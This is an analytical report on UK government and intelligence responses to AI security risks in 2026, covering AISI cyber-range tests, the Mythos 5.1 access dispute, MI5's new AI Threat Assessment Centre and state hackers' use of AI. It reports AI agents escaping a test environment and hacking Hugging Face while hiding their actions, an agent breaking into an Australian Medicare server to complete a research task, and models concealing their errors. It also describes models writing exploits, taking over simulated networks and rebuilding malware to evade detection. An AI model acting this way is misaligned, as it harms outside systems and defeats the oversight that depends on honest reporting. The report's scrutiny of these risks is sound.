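- Nick Andersen, for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- David Imbordino, for the cyber security directorate of the US National Security Agency

They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked organisations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install patches faster, deal with old software that no longer receives updates, limit who can reach important systems, and practise responding to a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. They also wanted defenders to use AI themselves, for instance to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour on a network.

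The statement is unclear about what would happen within months. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced models would be widely available within the year, and pointed out that the agencies cited no classified sources. The agencies also gave no probability, unlike the NCSC in its 2025 forecast.

On CyberScoop's reading, the public evidence gives the claim decent support. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them should match the first version of Mythos between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, already managed one complete takeover in ten attempts, compared with Mythos's three. But AISI cautioned that the past gap could not show whether open models would repeat a jump as large as April's. In a separate exploit-writing test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running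 code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

### Old weaknesses and absent defenders

Attackers seldom need anything as capable as Mythos. Kendall and Jarvis said that most successful attacks rely on simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. They gave no figures, but security specialists generally agree, which is why every official warning of 2026 ended with the same advice that companies had been ignoring for years.

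For passwords and backups, this is a good reason to stay calm about AI that finds flaws, but it is a poor one for outdated software. Software is outdated when its owner has not installed the patches, and Mythos turned patches into attacks within hours in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Companies that took a month to update used to avoid harm most of the time. The advice to install patches has not changed, but companies now need to follow it faster. Some can't, because medical devices and factory controls often have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on a supplier for their updates.

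Doubts about the laboratory tests are harder to answer. Nobody monitors the network in AISI's ranges, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The attacker starts inside the network, and the designers have made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI acknowledged these limits and said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. It planned ranges with active defences, but the results it published in August still came from a range without active defences.

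The tests understate the danger in one respect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing improved a model's performance by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. Weak defences are also common outside the laboratory. A small firm or a village school may have nobody watching its network either, so AISI's simulation is realistic for them, though it is a much poorer guide to the risk for a large bank.

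The sceptics' best evidence is that attacks did not surge that summer. States did use AI in some hacking campaigns, but as late as November experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of known flaws. This may be partly because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while the models that anyone could download were still some months behind. If so, the lack of a surge is weak evidence about what will happen once those models catch up.

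## September to mid-October 2026: the government's new AI measures

By the end of July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, led the campaign through the group ControlAI. As Ahmed reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), Berger also wanted heavy investment in British AI because the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. She asked for "guardrails" as well, because formal recognition alone would restrict nobody.

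The campaign was mainly about AI that escapes human control, whereas the October briefing was reportedly about misuse. The campaign could cite a recent incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which the company's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Ahmed wrote that OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that an agent had got out, by which time the FBI had a report of the attack.

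On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the rules were for reporting such incidents and whether the AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

### A minister at Cabinet and a new taskforce

Andy Burnham had given Narayan a seat at Cabinet in July. Narayan is a minister of state, a rank below the secretaries of state who run departments, so he attends Cabinet without being a full member. Burnham told MPs in September that the change had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within government". The seat also meant that Narayan, as the minister responsible for AI, would normally have attended the intelligence chiefs' briefing, though nobody has published a list of attendees.

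The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce was set up at the same time. The government's announcement of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, named Narayan as its leader and Lord Vallance as its chair. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and worked on the Vaccines Taskforce during the Covid-19 pandemic. He reports directly to Burnham, while the AI Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is Britain's most senior civil servant. The AI Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. The announcement named no other members.

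Security was a small part of the Taskforce's stated job. Its remit was to direct the government's AI strategy, improve public services, raise economic growth and get the public sector using AI, though Narayan also mentioned securing the country. AISI, which tests AI for dangers, moved into the same office. This put it close to the Prime Minister, but also beside a team whose success depends on getting more of the government to use AI.

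Some outsiders thought the remit was too broad. The think tank British Progress argued in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that this mission should be leverage, meaning something to bargain with when another country controls the technology. It gave an example from June, when Donald Trump announced export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Britain lost access for three weeks. Anthropic's withdrawal affected all its customers, including Americans, but Washington had given the order and Britain had no say in it.

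### Anthropic withholds a model from AISI

In early September Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations without first letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI had no legal right to access the model. It relies on companies' goodwill, which until then had been enough to get it early access to the leading laboratories' models.

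The Financial Times broke the story, and on 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. That day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

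Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model, so the missing test at first looked like the company's own choice. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

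A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, unless American officials had already finished with it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but when it announced Mythos 5.1 it had said that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The White House's request is therefore probably a better explanation than a falling-out with AISI.

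The dispute was over by 12 October, at least for the time being. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and the government announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation" of models, without naming them. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

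### An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal

While Britain was arguing with Washington over access, Australia disclosed that an AI agent had broken into one of its government's systems. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and has a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the break-in, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November.

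OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics site and found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password.

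OpenAI did not report the break-in for almost twelve weeks. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

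Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. He called it "unacceptable" and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The government said three other government systems might have been compromised.

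The Australian government and OpenAI gave partly different accounts of what the agent took. The government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Both accounts can be true, because a non-public file need not contain anything about a patient, but OpenAI's finding rests on a review of its own agent.

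In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's delay. OpenAI may not have known until August, which would be worrying in a different way. It then took about another four weeks to send one email, to an inbox meant for members of the public. Australian officials were also slow, taking nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office.

No hostile state or terrorist was involved, so the case doesn't support the intelligence chiefs' reported warning about misuse. It is much better evidence for loss of control, though on a small scale, because an agent given a harmless research task broke into a government server to complete it. The missing safeguards make the case a poor guide to how public models behave, but they also show how a company's own tests can put outsiders at risk before it releases anything.

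### OpenAI's evidence to MPs

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents that came to light that month. In mid-September OpenAI had disclosed six others under a new system for reporting misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that models had hidden their errors in some of these incidents. On 6 October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had promised further disclosures, none as severe as those already public.

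On 13 October, OpenAI appeared before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had also called Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The committee had published some of its questions beforehand in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). They included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needed independent testing, and whether they would accept a legal duty to report serious incidents, including signs that human control was failing.

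OpenAI's listed witness was Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Constantin reported that the company told the MPs "I cannot assure the committee", and said that more incidents of AI acting without permission might come to light. It would have been hard to give any other honest answer, because OpenAI had found the Medicare breach only by searching old records, almost two months late, and nobody can promise that such a search has caught everything. The answer is also consistent with what Altman said, since he was talking about incidents that OpenAI already knew of, not those it might still find.

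The companies' representatives followed a panel that included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety. The last panel, from the government, consisted of Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and two senior officials, Cat Little and Alexandra Jones, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). On the same day, Ken McCallum announced in his annual speech that MI5 would house a new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

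### The measures of 12 October

Narayan had set out the government's plans the day before, in a speech at Imperial College London's science and technology incubator. He wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI. He also said that a major attack like the one in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK, as Woollacott reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). He did not say when, and "likely" does not have a fixed meaning for ministers as it does for intelligence analysts.

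No public account connects the measures to the Cabinet briefing, which may have come after them. The pilots behind the first measure were already complete or well under way. The wording of the official announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), shows how firm each commitment was.

| Measure | What the government said | Status on 12 October |
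|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in government cyber defence | It would extend a programme that began with two pilots | Decision |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | It would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill and related rules | Promise to explore |
| Near misses | It would "look at" how to identify and report them | Promise to explore |
| Incidents involving AI agents | The NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond | Work begun, no plan announced |
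| AI verification | Details of support would follow "in the coming months" | Promise of a later announcement |

The pilots behind the first measure had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and to detect possible attacks. If most of those fixes were real, the government did far better than Anthropic's Project Glasswing, where maintainers had patched under 1 per cent of the findings after five months. The comparison somewhat favours the government, because a department can repair its own systems without waiting for volunteers elsewhere to check a report. Some of the potential vulnerabilities may also have been flaws that no attacker could have used. Stan reported that Narayan was setting up a task force to protect government systems, separate from the one that Vallance chairs.

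The Bill was the only one of the five measures already in Parliament's timetable. As introduced in November 2025, it would update the 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. It would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, which would have to give first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours. The government now wanted to see whether the Bill and the rules around it could also protect these services from AI, including systems that evade human oversight. It did not publish an amendment. The Bill was in the House of Lords on 13 October, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December.

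These rules mostly apply to the organisations an attack might hit. For example, a hospital might have to prepare for a rogue agent, while the company that built the agent would have no new duty. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests it had hospitals and utilities in mind more than AI developers.

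A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines have long reported theirs, because the same mistake may bring down a plane the next time. The Australian agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare is a good example, since reporting it might have led someone to look at what the agent did next. The government did not say who would report, to whom, or whether reporting would be compulsory. If it were voluntary, companies with a lot to hide would have less reason than others to take part.

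The plans for AI agents cover how to respond after something has gone wrong. The government thought a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it was used to. An agent can repeat a successful attack on many targets within minutes, and officials might not know at first whose agent it was or who could switch it off. Rough describes the government's plan as an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly likened to first responders. On 12 October the NCSC and AISI were still working out what the capability would do.

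AI verification means checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. At present, outsiders often have to take the developer's word, as Australia did over patients' records. The government said Britain had some of the field's leading organisations, but put off giving details of its support.

### Whether to bind the developers

Narayan also told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This request had no legal force at the time. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Rough noted that the government had not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers new powers to make rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by mid-October.

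Parliamentary committees pressed the government to do more both before and after the October speech. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that developers could pass liability to the organisations that used their systems, and that the law did not target the people who made them. It reached this view mainly out of concern about discrimination, privacy and redress, unlike the critics who focused on security.

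After the hearing of 13 October, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including that AISI had no legal right to see models, that there was no duty to report incidents, and that no one had the power to halt a model's deployment.

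Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. On 12 October he said "we will legislate wherever necessary", but that the government would not rely on law alone. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a detailed law written in 2024 could have missed the risks from agents that dominated the summer of 2026. But the manifesto promise was more than two years old, and Narayan did not say what would make a law necessary if that summer's events had not.

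A law might have made little difference to the Mythos 5.1 dispute. Anthropic held the model back while the US government wanted to see it first, and Parliament cannot overrule the White House. Parliament could have barred the model from sale in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't yet offering it there. Diplomacy restored access, though with the weakness that Narayan himself admitted.

The case for compulsory incident reporting is much stronger. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach for around four weeks before writing to a public tip-off address. A legal deadline and a named official to notify would have dealt with both problems without requiring agreement on how dangerous the model was. Burnham moved partway towards compulsory reporting on 30 November, when he included rapid incident reporting among four principles for AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

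## 13 October 2026: MI5's public account of the AI threat

The day after Narayan set out the government's measures, Ken McCallum gave MI5's annual threat update at Thames House, its London headquarters, and then took journalists' questions. This was the fullest public account of the AI threat that any of the three chiefs gave in the month they briefed the Cabinet.

McCallum probably told ministers some of the same things, but his public account is not a record of the Cabinet briefing. He spoke only for MI5, and the states and extremists he described could listen too, so he had good reason to leave out anything that would reveal how MI5 watches them. Ministers could also question him in a way the public can't.

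### McCallum's claims about AI

Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) and CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) together report most of what McCallum said about AI. He described some dangers as already present and others as possible.

| Subject | Status, as McCallum described it | Support he is reported to have given |
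|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and defence | Happening | None |
| Propaganda tailored to individuals | Happening, or at least possible now | None |
| Terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods | Happening | MI5 had caught some |
| AI-enabled drones | A new challenge, unclear whether seen in a plot | None |
| Biological weapons | Possible, not yet seen | None |
| Unsophisticated attackers gaining ability | Possible, depending on guardrails | None |
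| An actor that can outthink people | Without precedent | None |

McCallum said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". CNN's headline said AI was supercharging "rising threats", which leaves out the defenders. McCallum's version fits the public evidence from 2026 better, because the models that could write exploits were also finding flaws for defenders to fix.

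It is less clear whether he said that AI was producing tailored propaganda or only that it could. Reuters reported that it was, whereas Constantin wrote that it could. For example, a recruiter could give a model somebody's posts and ask for a message that would appeal to that person. Recruiters have always done this by hand, but a model can do it for thousands of people at once.

On terrorism, McCallum said that MI5 had caught people "seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. Khanna summarised this as terrorists "already exploiting" AI, which goes further than McCallum did. McCallum's wording was close to that of 2025, when he said that terrorists "try to" use AI, so it firmed up less than Khanna's summary suggests. The new word, "caught", indicates that MI5 has real cases, but not how many, whether anyone was charged, or whether AI helped the plotters.

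The people MI5 catches may not be typical either. A company that runs a commercial chatbot has a record of what users ask, and may notice if someone asks about a target. If that person runs a downloaded model at home instead, the only record is on their own computer, and MI5 would usually need another reason to look there.

McCallum added that AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist". Defenders can jam the radio link between an ordinary drone and its pilot, but a drone that recognises and follows its target by itself may not need a link. None of the reports mentions a terrorist plot in Britain that used such a drone.

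His greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons, or even create new pathogens. According to CNN, he said this had not yet happened. He gave no estimate of how likely it was, so he seems to have put it first because of how many people such a weapon could kill.

### Guardrails and an actor smarter than people

McCallum also worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain a "capability uplift" from AI if governments did not put effective guardrails around the technology. His warning is therefore partly a prediction about what ministers will do. "Guardrails" might mean laws, safeguards that developers build into their models, or both. Neither would do much to restrict the use of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

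If he is right about unsophisticated attackers, MI5's work would become much harder. Amateur plotters often fail because they lack skill, or because they ask someone for help and that person turns out to be an informant or an undercover officer. A plotter who could ask a model instead might avoid both problems. The concern therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but he offered no public evidence that plotters had started to use models this way.

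His last claim, about AI itself, was that human history had given us "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had talked about systems that might one day escape human control. This time he explained that such a system would be hard to deal with because it could outthink the people trying to stop it.

He is right that there is no precedent, but that is not evidence of how likely or how close such an actor is. The lack of precedent also weakens his authority on the point. Khanna quoted him as saying that after 30 years of judging threats at MI5 he was "not easy to alarm". Those threats came from people, and his judgement deserves a lot of weight on terrorists or foreign spies, but he has no more experience than anyone else of an AI system cleverer than its makers.

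### AI's place in the speech

Most of the figures and named cases that the press reported from the speech had nothing to do with AI. MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years, and its work on state threats was now about equal to its work on terrorism. McCallum said that MI5 devoted more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War. He was comparing resources, though CNN took him to mean that the threat was greater than during the Cold War. MI5 had roughly 2,000 staff in the early 1990s and has had more than 5,000 in recent years, so it could devote more resources to state threats than it did then even if the threat were smaller.

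The caseload figure has a similar weakness. It counts what MI5 decided to investigate, and MI5 has looked much harder for hostile state activity since Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The extra scrutiny probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rise is so large.

McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one". He mentioned a cyberattack on Poland's energy infrastructure and an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone full of explosives. The month before, British prosecutors had charged a man with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. McCallum thought Russia was acting from weakness. European countries have expelled about 1,000 Russian officials since the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia now has to rely on volunteers and hired criminals. Russia denies carrying out hostile acts in Britain.

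Iran also uses criminals. Police had made more than 50 arrests over plots linked to Iran, many of them aimed at British Jews. McCallum saw a change in Iran's targets, which now included military sites. The month before, police had arrested several men over a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, an airbase that American forces use, and later released them on bail. Burnham said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was "almost certainly" behind the suspected plot, which Iranian officials deny.

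McCallum accused China of espionage. MI5 had warned universities about it two weeks earlier, and Britain's first convictions for national security offences connected to Beijing had come earlier in 2026.

He said a terrorist attack was "highly likely", which is the official definition of "severe", the second highest of Britain's five threat levels. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reported that the clearest trend of the past year was extreme anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances turning into plans for violence. Information from an MI5 investigation concerning a 13-year-old in the UK helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State were also still directing and inspiring attacks.

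The press reports connect none of these cases to AI. But if AI does help unsophisticated attackers, the criminals whom Russia and Iran hire would be among the first to benefit, and a foreign government could get better work from the same cheap recruits.

This public account could reflect his real view, and so could the remark in The Times that AI was the most important thing for ministers to think about, although the two seem at first to conflict. MI5 can investigate a hired arsonist without help from the Cabinet, but it cannot decide whether to regulate AI companies or how to keep Britain's access to American models. A threat that makes up a small part of MI5's present work could therefore still be the one that most needs ministers' attention.

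### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum also announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), a body within MI5 whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". According to Constantin, it draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious organised crime.

The centre will produce "all-source" assessments, which combine every kind of evidence, secret and public, into an overall judgement. Agencies often report from one kind of evidence, such as intercepted messages or a human source. The NCSC already produces all-source assessments of cyberattacks.

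Suppose MI5 learns that an extremist has been asking a chatbot how to make a toxin. Its investigators may know whether the person is serious. AISI can test whether the chatbot's answers are correct and more useful than a textbook. The National Crime Agency may know whether criminal suppliers would sell the ingredients. Any one of these facts can mislead on its own, because a determined extremist with a useless answer is much less dangerous than one with a good answer and a supplier. AITAC's analysts would weigh the evidence together and tell ministers how worried to be.

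When asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico report that Constantin cites. Without it, departments might give ministers competing views. In April 2026, ministers and Ofcom had already sent companies letters with different accounts of AISI's findings on Mythos. A company that received both letters would have had trouble deciding how much to spend.

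MI5 has not said how many people will work at AITAC, who will run it, what it will cost or whether it will publish anything.

### The two older centres

MI5 already houses two similar bodies. The government set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) in 2003 to bring together intelligence on international terrorism in one place, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Bali bombings of 2002. JTAC sets the national terrorism threat level, according to ProtectUK, the counter-terrorism police's advice site. The public sees the level and a short explanation, but not the assessments behind it.

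The Joint State Threats Assessment Team (JSTAT) followed in June 2017. It covers espionage, assassination, interference in democracy and threats to the economy. According to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*, the team's staff come from many departments, and it reports to a board of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and policy departments. MI5's director general is ultimately responsible for it.

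If AITAC follows the same pattern, McCallum will be responsible for a centre that has to decide whether warnings about AI, including his own, are exaggerated. The board and the staff from other bodies would offer some protection, and JTAC has worked under a similar arrangement for more than twenty years. An analyst who thinks the director general has overstated something would still be in an awkward position.

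AI also overlaps with the existing centres' subjects. A terrorist who uses AI could be a matter for JTAC or AITAC, and a Chinese hacking group that uses it could be one for JSTAT, AITAC or the NCSC. Unless someone has decided which body leads on such cases, the new centre could add another competing view.

AITAC will also depend more on private companies than the older centres do, because developers hold much of the best evidence about a new model, whereas MI5 can recruit an informant in a terrorist group. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI has been highly effective so far, but that its early access to new models has been under threat. If a company withholds a model from AISI again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, AITAC will probably have no independent test results for it.

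### Whether there should be a single version of the truth

With a single assessment, ministers can't pick whichever department's view suits them, and officials can spend their time on what to do instead of arguing over what is happening. The experts also have to talk to each other before they go to the Cabinet.

The danger is that everyone will then make the same mistake. In May 2005 JTAC lowered its assessment of the terrorist threat to Britain, and on 7 July four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later concluded that lowering the level had not been unreasonable on the intelligence available, and that keeping it higher would probably not have changed the outcome. JTAC had no sign of the plot, so a rival assessment might well have been wrong too.

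Hidden dissent is a bigger worry. A well-known British example is the dossier on Iraq's weapons that the government published in September 2002. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on chemical and biological weapons, complained in writing that parts of it were too certain. His managers told him that another report, which his team was not allowed to see, settled the matter. MI6 withdrew that report in 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Lord Butler's review found that Jones's experts should have seen it. Readers of the dossier could not have known that the specialists disagreed with parts of it.

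AI is particularly prone to this problem because people who study it closely disagree about basic matters, such as how much laboratory tests reveal about real attacks. A compromise between two groups of experts might describe a view that none of them holds. AITAC could avoid this by recording who disagrees and why. The American intelligence agencies did so in their 2002 estimate on Iraq, which included a dissent from the State Department's analysts. The dissent did not prevent the war, but anyone who read the estimate could see the disagreement. It is not known whether AITAC will do the same.

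Outside experts have commented more on the speech than on how the centre should work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, who studies extremism, said AITAC made sense because any militant group with internet access could produce highly personalised content. But she thought McCallum had understated the role of social media algorithms in radicalising young people. Those algorithms are also AI, though older than chatbots, and MI5 has not said whether AITAC will cover them.

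Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, was less impressed and compared the speech to the script of a spy film. The comparison is unfair to the parts about cyberattacks and about terrorists MI5 had caught, but fairer to the parts about bioweapons and an actor that can outthink us, where McCallum gave the public little evidence except his word.

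## What hostile states were doing with AI by autumn 2026

No press report of McCallum's speech mentions a specific case of a hostile state using AI. AI companies have published many such cases, because spies and propagandists often use the same commercial models as everyone else. When a company finds a suspicious account, it can read the user's requests and try to work out who was behind it.

### A Chinese hacking campaign in 2025

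In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its model Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and did not name the victims.

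Human operators chose the targets and lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the start of each attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and telling it to go ahead.

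Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and a two-minute decision about whom to attack can matter more than hours of scanning. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery.

Outside researchers doubted the story. Several complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders would need to check it. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that hackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.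 Anthropic also had to correct its initial claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often several per second.

The complaint about missing evidence is fair, especially for the attribution, since Anthropic gave no public reasons for blaming China. LeCun's point about motive is a reason to want more evidence, but it does not show that the campaign was invented or exaggerated. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now, because by the following spring AISI had watched a model take over a whole simulated network by itself, though AISI's testers did not have to trick the model first.

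### Spying in 2026

The most detailed case of 2026 is Russian, and this time Anthropic published technical traces. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, describes a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone makers. One operator wrote in Russian, and the group's methods and targets resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Britain and the United States have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described some of the same activity in July.

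The group used AI at every stage, from writing and sending deceptive emails to running parts of the break-ins and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People picked the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

The group stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may have appeared only in the group's plans.

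The evidence of state involvement is weaker in a Chinese case from the same report. Operators probably based in Changsha targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and had Claude search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The operators collected foreign military documents that would interest Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic did not say Beijing directed them. It said they had concentrated their hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

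Anthropic linked another group to Iran but did not explain how it made the link. The group used Claude to disguise malware and to profile hundreds of people in Israel and in Jewish organisations abroad, starting from a list of names it already had. Anthropic did not report that anyone used the profiles in an attack, but the profiles would still worry MI5, which has been dealing with Iranian-backed plots against British Jews.

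Some of the Chinese cases involved watching or recruiting people rather than hacking. A local state security bureau asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In another case, someone who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in, though it refused several other requests. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

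Other investigators have found evidence of AI use in the malware itself, which is useful because it does not depend on a company's records of its users. In July 2025 Ukraine's government cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that queried a Chinese open-weight model during an attack. It attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reported that two other kinds of malware used by suspected Russian hackers against Ukrainian organisations contained AI-written filler code meant to make the programs look harmless. Notes left in the code of one of them revealed the filler.

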